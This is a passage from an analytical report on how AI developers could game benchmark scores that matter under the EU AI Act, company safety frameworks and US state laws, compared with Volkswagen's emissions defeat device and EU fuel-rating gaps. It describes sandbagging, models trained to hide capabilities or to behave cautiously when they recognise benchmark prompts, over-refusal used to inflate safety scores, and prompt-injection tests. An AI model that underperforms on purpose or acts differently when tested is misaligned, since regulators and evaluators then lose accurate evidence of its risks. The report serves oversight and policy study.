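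Signatories must define tiers for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer chooses the tiers, decides whether the risk is acceptable and may proceed only if it is. Benchmarks are one of several permitted kinds of evidence, alongside expert attacks on the model and experiments on how much it helps people with a task. A score can therefore influence the decision to release a model, but the developer largely decides how much.

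The Code requires developers to minimise the risk that weak elicitation or sandbagging by the model will deflate its scores. Their testing must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the tools that customers will use with it. They must also budget for engineers to find software bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's capabilities.

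The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares company practice with these requirements and notes that Anthropic allowed flexible limits on the length of answers in cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On some tests related to weapons, Anthropic reported results that counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. This way of counting raises scores, so it is the cautious choice in a test for danger, though it would make the model look better in a product launch.

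A developer must also have independent external evaluators test the model, normally giving them at least 20 business days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. The developer does not need external evaluators if the model is comparable to one already accepted as safe, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which helps keep private test items secret.

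Unlike Arena, the Code allows developers to test a different version of a model from the one they release. It calls for developers to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, because someone may find a way around the safeguards in the public version. In reports to the EU's AI Office, developers must describe every version they release and how scores differ between versions and settings. After release, they should give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. A developer that tested one variant and released another, as Meta did with Maverick, would have to explain the difference to the AI Office.

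The developer must report all evaluation results relevant to the risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. This limits selective disclosure more than Arena's policy does. But the developer still decides which results are relevant, and the reports go to the AI Office in confidence.

Siméon Campos of the nonprofit SaferAI argued in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that this design limits gaming because an individual measure is harder to exploit when it serves a higher aim. The Code requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the goal of reducing systemic risk, so a developer that met the letter of a testing rule with a useless test would still be in breach. But the AI Office has to notice that the test was useless, and that takes time, access and expertise.

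### An exemption that depends on benchmark scores

In one place the Code attaches a direct benefit to a low score. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error.
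3. No known difference between the models, and no other reason, suggests a material increase in the risk.

For that risk, the developer then needs no external evaluators and does not have to give outsiders free access after release. The reference model must be one the developer knows well, usually one of its own. It must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through a full risk assessment.

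A self-interested developer would want the new model to score low and the reference model to score high. It could run the old model with every useful tool and the new one with a bare prompt. It could also exploit chance. Suppose the developer compares two equally capable models on five benchmarks, and each score has an independent random error. Without a margin, the new model has a 50% chance of scoring lower on each benchmark and a 3% chance of scoring lower on all five. If the developer runs the new model three times on each benchmark and keeps the lowest score, those chances rise to 75% and 24%. This is private testing on Arena in reverse, and it would also help a developer whose new model was slightly more capable than the reference.

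The other two conditions limit the damage, as does the rule that the benchmarks must meet the Code's standards for evaluation. The developer must also allow for measurement error and justify the exemption to the AI Office. But the developer is the first to judge whether it qualifies, and if it gets the exemption, it avoids the external test most likely to reveal a mistake.

### A single capability score

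In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts to inform the application of the Act. Two of them would give benchmarks a much more definite role, but both state that they do not represent the Commission's position.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmark scores into one number using principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising many correlated measurements in a few. In their example, they ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They then put the scores on a common scale and calculated the weighted sum that differs most between models. This sum, called the first principal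 component, accounted for 69% of the variation. The researchers interpret it as general capability because a model that is good at one benchmark tends to be good at the others.

With scores written as fractions, so that 70% is 0.70, the result is:

Capability = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A regulator would choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, though the researchers thought a newer model, such as o1 or Claude Sonnet 4, was more realistic by July 2025. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

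In a test of the method, adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the scores changed the order of fewer than 2% of all pairs of models. Dropping any one benchmark also changed little. These tests suggest that the ranking is stable when errors are accidental, but a developer trying to game it would choose its errors deliberately. In the example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gets 1.11, just above the threshold, and would fall below the threshold if it got about seven more of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions wrong.

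The example also contains an accidental case of weak elicitation. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, came 31st of 33, behind several much smaller models, because it kept reaching its token limit before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues report the problem and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. Still, a single setting put a leading model far below the legal threshold in the example, and a developer could choose such a setting on purpose and describe it as a cost limit.

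To save money, the researchers propose testing in steps. In their example, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities and needs no further tests. This saves small developers a lot of work, but it removes some of the protection gained by combining benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 79.2% on MMLU-Pro and had the highest combined result, 3.11. If its developer had lowered the MMLU-Pro score to just below 65%, testing would have stopped there, and nobody would have calculated the combined result, which would still have been about 2.7, nearly three times the threshold.

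Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several remedies for deliberate underperformance. They would specify the prompts and settings in detail, forbid training on the test items to raise or lower scores, and let the regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator gets a substantially better score with the same method. They also expect concern for reputation to discourage underperformance, since reporting a weak score to the regulator makes a developer's product look weak.

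The override is the strongest of these remedies because a developer cannot prevent it by choosing a poor setup, provided the regulator reruns the test. Reputation is a weaker protection because it works only while customers care about the same benchmarks, and developers stop advertising results on benchmarks that nearly every new model solves. The researchers suspected in 2025 that HumanEval had reached this stage. They also suggested including part of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned four months after the proposal appeared.

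Where high scores trigger extra duties, a model that had memorised the benchmarks would score too high, and its developer might face requirements meant for more capable models. The developer would therefore want to remove benchmark questions from the training data, which competition for leaderboard places gives it little reason to do.

Researchers also disagree about whether one number can represent capability. The *ADELE technical blog*, which promotes a rival method, objects that the components depend on which models and benchmarks researchers include, and that models are often strong at one kind of task and weak at another. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the first point, and the main component in their example leaves out 31% of the variation. The second objection matters more for a regulator, because a model could be unusually good at the one task that makes it dangerous.

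### A double trigger

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) tries to solve that problem by adding safety benchmarks to capability benchmarks. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do, while safety benchmarks measure how readily it produces harmful output or behaves in harmful ways.

Under Vanschoren's proposal, all models would first take a cheap test of general capability, with some checks for manipulation and loss of human control. Models that score low and show no warning signs would normally need no more testing. The others, and any model intended for a sensitive field such as medicine, would go on to safety benchmarks for specific risks. A group of experts would set the thresholds. Vanschoren asks for "robust mechanisms to prevent gaming" but does not detail them. He describes one existing benchmark, AILuminate, that mixes public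 and private prompts for this purpose.

A developer would want a low score on the capability test and a high score on the safety test. It could achieve both honestly, but it could also weaken the first test and train the model to recognise the prompts in the second. A better safety score also may not mean less danger, and Vanschoren himself describes safety benchmarks as immature and incomplete.

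The proposal leaves open whether a model must fail both tests to count as a systemic risk. Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities alone are enough. Good safety scores could support a provider's argument for an exception but could not replace the capability test unless the law changed.

Neither proposal appears in the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that month, did not change Article 51. The Commission could adopt a benchmark in a separate delegated act, but no such act is publicly known.

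### The companies' own thresholds

Several developers had written rules of this kind before the law required them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in place in November 2025. A framework generally describes dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will apply when a model reaches those capabilities.

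Most of the thresholds are described in words rather than set as scores. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for those that could open new ones. Company staff decide which level applies by looking at many results rather than relying on any one benchmark score.

Uncertainty can count against the developer in such a system. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for them, but it could no longer rule this out. A weak test would help a self-interested developer if safeguards applied only once a test had proved danger, but it helps little under a rule like Anthropic's, because a weak test cannot rule danger out.

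xAI is an exception to the preference for words. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 makes release depend on two numbers. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, and must be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a public benchmark of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. Outsiders can check a figure like that far more easily than a judgement about "severe harm". But the company can also train towards a public test, and it chose the limit itself.

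A company can also change a threshold instead of gaming the test. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Code requires signatories to record how and why they changed a framework and to send the new version to the regulator, the AI Office, within five business days, but it does not require the office to approve the change.

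### American laws and the White House accord

The American rules rely even less on scores. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and may not make materially false statements about that risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in its final form. Both laws let developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so a firm that sets an easy threshold and describes it truthfully can comply.

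Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported them accurately, which would have settled several of the disputes over product launches. The law doesn't require companies to reach a particular score, so how much the audits add depends on whether auditors judge the quality of the tests or only confirm that they took place.

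Two California bills concern the people who do such checks. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in court against claims for harm. This would have rewarded good results on whatever tests the certifier used, and developers could have looked for the most lenient certifier. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, with conduct rules meant to keep them honest, but it set no standard for models.

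On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for AI safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Like the state laws, it is about process, so it gives developers no score to aim for, but they could still choose which results to show the auditor.

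### Who gains from which score

The table shows which way a self-interested developer would push the result under each of these instruments. For the two proposals, it shows what would happen if the Commission adopted them.

| Instrument | What is measured | Who runs the test | What a high result brings | Developer's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 presumption | Training computation | Developer counts | Systemic-risk duties | Lower |
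| AI Act, capability criterion and Annex XIII | General capability, with other factors | Not fixed; the Commission can test | Systemic-risk duties | Lower |
| Code of Practice, risk tiers | Dangerous capabilities | Developer and external evaluators | More safeguards, or no release | Lower |
| Code of Practice, exemption | Benchmark scores against a reference model | Developer | Loss of the exemption | Lower for the new model, higher for the reference |
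| Proposed capability score | Weighted benchmark scores | Developer or regulator | Systemic-risk duties | Lower |
| Proposed safety trigger | Resistance to harmful use | Not fixed | A more favourable risk assessment | Higher |
| Most company frameworks | Dangerous capabilities | Developer, sometimes outsiders | More safeguards | Lower |
| xAI's MASK limit | Rate of dishonest answers | Developer | No release at or above the limit | Lower |
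| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Computation and revenue | Developer counts | Duties to publish and report | Lower, but no test score counts |
| SB 315 and White House accord | Company procedures | Independent auditor | No score; a good audit protects reputation | A favourable audit |

Developers mostly have an incentive to score low on these evaluations, whereas on a leaderboard they want to score high. But the skills that make a model dangerous are often ones that customers pay for, so a company that advertises the best programming model in the world can't easily tell a regulator that it is poor at finding software flaws. This conflict offers less protection against deliberately low scores when the test covers something no customer wants, such as help with making a pathogen, because a low score there doesn't lose the company any business.

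### Enforcement

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments of July 2026 postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, which are in a different part of the Act.

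No fine or recall under these powers is publicly known, nor is any decision that depended on a benchmark score. This is weak evidence that developers have tested honestly. The powers are new, and Campos expected the AI Office to begin gradually and concentrate on some areas first. Much of what developers and the AI Office tell each other is also confidential, so the office could question a test and have it repeated without the public knowing.

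The Commission's most important power against gaming is access to the model, which lets it rerun a suspicious test under better conditions. A developer that expects a rerun has much less to gain from a weak test. If reruns are rare, the developer's own score will usually go unchallenged.

For now, most of these laws use computation to determine which developers they cover. Documents show what the developers did, and people judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code's exemption comes closest to making a legal benefit depend on benchmark scores alone, but it applies only to signatories and has two further conditions. Scores also have an indirect influence, because they are often the main evidence behind people's judgements. To exploit them today, a developer has to persuade someone with a misleading test, which is harder than keeping a score below a published threshold. If the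 Commission adopted a capability threshold by delegated act, developers could aim to score below it.

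## Whether safety scores can change while the risk does not

A regulator who relies on a safety score assumes that the score changes when the danger does. Research on safety benchmarks shows that scores for good behaviour often rise for reasons unrelated to safety work. There is less evidence about cases where a developer's weak testing understates dangerous abilities, partly because outsiders have trouble recognising a weak test.

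### Safety scores that follow capability

Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how many benchmarks make this possible. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, into one capability score per model, using the statistical method that Hobbhahn and colleagues later proposed for the AI Act. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, with every safety score arranged so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one reverses the other.

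| Benchmark or measure | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Agreement with human preferences | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | Match between confidence and accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
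| Sycophancy | Not adopting a user's mistaken answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure TruthfulQA was as much a capability test as any of them. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, which would probably also know more about biological weapons. A regulator who saw only ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores would record an improvement while the risk of misuse grew.

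A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, which helps their users. But the score can't show whether the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable.

The choice of formula alone can create the problem. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence, while model B answers 95% correctly and always reports 100% confidence. Model A is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, while model B is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure of confidence estimates, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Model B gets the better score, 0.05 against 0.24, because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated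 with accuracy at 95.5%, while calibration error alone correlated at 20.1%.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, has some questions that the accompanying passage answers and others that it leaves open. BBQ's designers included the answerable questions as a control, and results on them correlated with capability at 76.8%. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless publicly presented results on them as a safety metric.

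### Later audits

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for analysis. Capability benchmarks with the same declared subject generally ranked models in a similar order, but benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content often did not. Many pairs of benchmarks on the same safety subject had correlations near or below zero. A developer that wants to report a good result on "bias" can therefore pick the benchmark on which its model does best.

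Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ resembles results on reasoning tests more than results on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong, which the passage doesn't reveal. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Such errors may not fully explain the resemblance, since Ren and colleagues had found a positive link between accuracy and capability only for the questions that the passage does answer.

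Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer can raise a refusal score by making its model more cautious about everything. A regulator can detect this by testing the model on both kinds of request.

An extreme version of the same trick works on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe catches all the unsafe ones and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that five of 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records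 to some degree.

Wang and colleagues also ran AgentHarm, which gives a model harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes. Their safety score gives a model that tries and fails the same credit as one that refuses. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only about 30% on difficult science questions. Incompetence can't be the only reason it ranked first, because the slightly weaker Mistral-Nemo was among the less safe models. Wang and colleagues are independent researchers who ran each model once and call their analysis exploratory, but the F1 result is arithmetic and does not depend on their sample.

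### Which risks the questions cover

Using many benchmarks at once helps a regulator avoid these problems only if the benchmarks cover the relevant risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and 9 propensities (things it tends to do) from the EU's Code of Practice.

Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. The researchers then chose the AI model whose labels best matched the experts', Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used it to label the whole collection. A question could have several labels.

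| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
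| Automated AI research | 0 |

Suppose a regulator scored a model by the share of all these questions it did well on. Improving by one percentage point on the hallucination questions would add about 1,046 successes, while failing every question about cyberattacks would remove 31. A developer could therefore let the model become dangerous at hacking and still report a better score. Giving each category equal weight would correct this for cyberattacks, but no weighting would help with evading human oversight, because none of the questions cover it.

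Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, and the researchers counted a wrong factual answer as a hallucination. A model that learns more facts therefore gets a better score on this "propensity", as Ren and colleagues would predict.

Tests for these dangers do exist, despite the zeros. Prandi and colleagues left out programming benchmarks and SecureBio, a biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic report. They acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests from bodies such as METR. WMDP, a public benchmark, tests the weapons-related knowledge that these six benchmarks barely cover.

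The exact counts also make the labels look more certain than they are. The experts' sample probably contained none of the 31 cyberattack questions, so it could not show whether Gemini recognises that category. Gemini also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, a questionable label for an academic exam. Even so, the imbalance between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for ordinary labelling errors to explain.

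### Low scores from weak tests

Research cited by Eriksson and colleagues shows that a developer who wants a low score on a test for dangerous abilities can train its model to hide selected ones. Weak elicitation, which means making too little effort to draw out what a model can do, is harder to notice. Each choice that weakens the test, such as setting a short limit on answers or giving engineers two days instead of two weeks, has an ordinary justification, usually cost.

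An outsider who sees only the score can't tell whether the model lacked the ability, declined to use it or ran into a software problem. Researchers with no reason to cheat also get misleading results this way. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from an earlier study. The correlation was only 0.25 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.74 on ten others, and they attributed the difference to how the models had formatted their answers.

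Unusable outputs can affect a safety score even more when testers decide how to count them. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%, depending on the model. Suppose a model with 38.7% usable outputs resists 70% of the attacks in those outputs. Its overall resistance rate is 27% if the tester counts every unusable output as a successful attack, and 88% if the tester counts them all as safe.

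xAI's persuasion tests show how little a published result may reveal. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 won 12% of games of MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get another to say a secret word without the other noticing the manipulation. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that its successor won none, and xAI concluded that the new model posed no risk from advanced persuasion. The new model may have been worse at the game, it may have been unwilling to play because xAI had trained it to be more honest, or the test may have malfunctioned. The card gives one number and no transcripts, so readers cannot tell which explanation is correct.

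Full transcripts would help because they show cut-off answers, failed tools and refusals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies share transcripts so that evaluators can verify results and find incorrect methods, but warns that the transcripts might reveal hazardous information. Companies could remove the most sensitive parts before sharing them.

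Repeating the test is more informative but not conclusive. If an external evaluator gets 40% where the developer got 20%, the developer's test was too weak, but the developer may only have been less skilled. If the evaluator also gets 20%, both may have missed a better method. A regulator who wants to punish deliberate underperformance would need evidence of intent, such as internal messages or an abandoned run with a higher score. It is easier to require a retest whenever a credible outsider gets a much higher score, whatever the reason.

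### What developers disclose

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the written safety policies of 12 developers, including their commitments to share test results. For these commitments, Anthropic received 77% of the available marks, OpenAI and Microsoft 64%, and Google DeepMind 43%. The lowest score was 0%. None of the 12 had promised to let external evaluators report independently and without suppression.

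These ratings cover what companies promise, and companies sometimes do better in practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let METR publish without their approval. But METR had needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper recommends a standing arrangement in which evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, while developers may remove only narrowly defined material.

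Published results also leave large gaps. To choose their six benchmarks, Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and listed 23 benchmarks in common use. All five companies reported MMLU, but TruthfulQA, BBQ and SecureBio each had results from only two. When a result is missing, readers can't tell whether the company skipped the test, preferred one of its own or disliked the score.

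Some safety reports appear late. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had not published a system card, the usual safety report. The model card is dated 20 August. Nolan also reported that xAI and other developers had committed in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about their models' risk assessments.

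Requiring more documentation would not be enough, because a developer can document a weak test thoroughly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting evaluations, warns that developers may present a completed form as proof of a rigorous test.

### A release limit at xAI

xAI's limit on dishonesty comes close to a direct test of what a company does when a score decides a release. Under its framework of August 2025, a model had to stay below 50% on the 1,000 questions of MASK. Grok 4's rate was 43%. In November, Grok 4.1 came out at 46% in its ordinary configuration and 49% in the one that reasons before answering.

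None of the published evidence shows that xAI altered the result, although a score just under a limit is grounds for suspicion. If the company had been willing to invent a number, it could have reported one further below the limit. It also published other unfavourable results in the same card, including a rise in sycophancy from 7% to 19% and 23% in the two configurations.

The result was too close to the limit to be strong evidence that the model's true rate was below it. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of situations in which a model might lie, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would then score 49% or lower about a quarter of the time.

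The rate xAI calculates can also change while the model's tendency to lie stays the same, because an answer counts as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief about the question and contradicts it. Suppose a model lies on 60% of the questions about which it has a consistent belief. If it has such beliefs about 80% of all questions, its rate across all questions is 48% and it passes, but if it has them about 90%, its rate is 54% and it fails.

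A model's instructions also affect its score. xAI found that Grok 4 lied less when the standing instructions that precede every conversation told it to be honest, and xAI used this method in the released product. This protects people who use the model with those instructions. If a business customer replaces them, the model may lie more often than the measured rate suggests.

The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* makes the more basic objection that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". If so, xAI could meet the limit honestly and by a wide margin without reducing the danger the framework was supposed to address.

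Whether a model meets the framework's other limit, an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions, depends on how that rate is defined. Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests in its reasoning configuration and 5% in the other. A separate filter missed 3% of direct questions about restricted biology, but 20% when the questioner used a trick to get past it. The filter's 3% would meet the limit, while 7% and 20% would not. xAI does not state in the card which figure it compared with the limit.

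In the same card, xAI disclosed that its earlier refusal results were wrong. It had reported in the Grok 4 card that the model answered practically none of thousands of harmful requests in six languages, but it had tested only the English ones. The error made the model look safer than a full test might have. As far as the card shows, xAI reported the error without outside pressure, which is some evidence of good faith.

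Microsoft's own tests had produced less favourable results. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4* rates the model as less aligned than others that it offers directly, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft used different tests, so both sets of results can be accurate.

xAI corrected a MASK result again in August 2026, five days after the date of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), and listed the change openly along with corrections to three other tests. By then it had published a new framework, so the old limit may no longer have applied.

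### Little gaming, or little to find

The xAI documents contain a near-miss, an error and some vague definitions, but no proven case of a developer altering a score that decided a release. The disputes over leaderboards and product launches include no such case either, and no legal duty depended on those results.

Developers may behave better when safety is at stake. A false safety report can bring fines and lasting distrust, and xAI's disclosures fit this explanation. But few scores have been binding so far, and outsiders have rarely been able to check them. The European Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. xAI chose its own limits, ran its own tests and decided whether it had passed.

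The absence of a proven case is only weak evidence that developers are honest, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that developers had gamed the scores on which three releases depended, and that outsiders had a 10% chance of discovering each case. The chance that no case became public would be 0.9³, or 73%, compared with 100% if no developer had cheated. If outsiders had an 80% chance of discovering each case, the chance that none became public would fall below 1%, and a clean record would be strong evidence of honesty. Present conditions are much closer to the 10% case, because evaluators depend on developers for access and often for permission to publish.

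## How firms have gamed official tests in other industries

For decades, car makers, schools and factories have faced official tests that affect whether a car can go on sale, how the authorities treat a school or whether a factory stays open. Their record is a better comparison than any leaderboard dispute for an AI developer whose legal duties depend on a score. Emissions tests are especially relevant because car makers benefit from a low result, as AI developers do in tests for dangerous capabilities.

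Researchers tend to study tests that they already suspect someone is gaming, so the studies of these industries are better evidence of how gaming happens and what reduces it than of how common it is among regulated firms.

### Volkswagen's software

Carmakers must certify that their cars meet federal emission limits before selling them in the United States, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during the official test. The software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It could do this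 because the test always followed the same procedure.

On the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. Volkswagen admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million cars, as Yacobucci (2015) reported for the Congressional Research Service.

Repeating the official test would not have exposed the software, because the cars did run clean on the test stand. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, measured emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use. Their results raised the questions that led regulators to the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. A week later it told all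 manufacturers that it would add checks for such software, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) shows.

Volkswagen tested the same car that it sold, unlike Meta, which entered one variant of Maverick on Arena and released another. Arena now requires the tested and released models to be identical, but a rule like that would not have caught Volkswagen. A developer could similarly train a model to answer cautiously whenever a prompt resembles a known safety benchmark.

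### The lawful gap in European fuel ratings

Carmakers have also lowered their official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) figures without breaking the law. In the European Union (EU), these figures come from a laboratory test in which a driver drives the car through a fixed series of speeds on a kind of treadmill. The figures already appeared on consumer labels when the EU announced limits on average CO2 emissions in 2007. If carmakers had left their fleets unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also began to base car taxes on the same figures.

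Carmakers paid the laboratories that ran the tests, and the rules left carmakers a lot of freedom. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) cites press and industry accounts that they removed optional equipment and side mirrors from test cars, taped over seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tyres. American law is much more explicit about the condition of the test car.

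To measure the effect, Reynaert and Sallee compared official ratings with fuel-card records from more than 250,000 Dutch drivers between 2004 and 2015. Each record gave the amount of fuel and the odometer reading, so they could calculate how much fuel a car actually used. The gap between actual and rated fuel use was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007. It then rose steeply, and cars from the 2014 model year used on average over 50% more fuel than their official rating. They estimate that about 65% of the improvement measured in laboratories since the policy began was false.

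Most of these drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could make the gap larger in every year, but it doesn't explain why the gap began to grow when the rules arrived, or why it grew similarly for all carmakers.

ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) uses different data, from a website where German drivers record their fuel use, and suggests a similar share. Between 2009 and 2022, official emissions of new combustion and hybrid cars fell by 28 grams per kilometre, but estimated real emissions fell by only 10 grams. About 64% of the official improvement therefore did not happen on the road.

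In 2017, the EU began to replace the test with one closer to normal driving. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) tracked the gap under both tests in a later ICCT report, also titled *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*

| Cars registered in | Official test | Real-world data | Real emissions above the official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' records | 4% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' records | 37% |
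| 2018 | Old | Drivers' records | 30% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' records | 8% |
| 2023 | New | Drivers' records | 12% |
| 2023 | New | On-board meters | 19% |
| 2023, plug-in hybrids only | New | On-board meters | 401% |

The new test immediately removed most of the gap. The gap then grew again by about 0.8 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2023, down from 2.2 points a year between 2001 and 2016.

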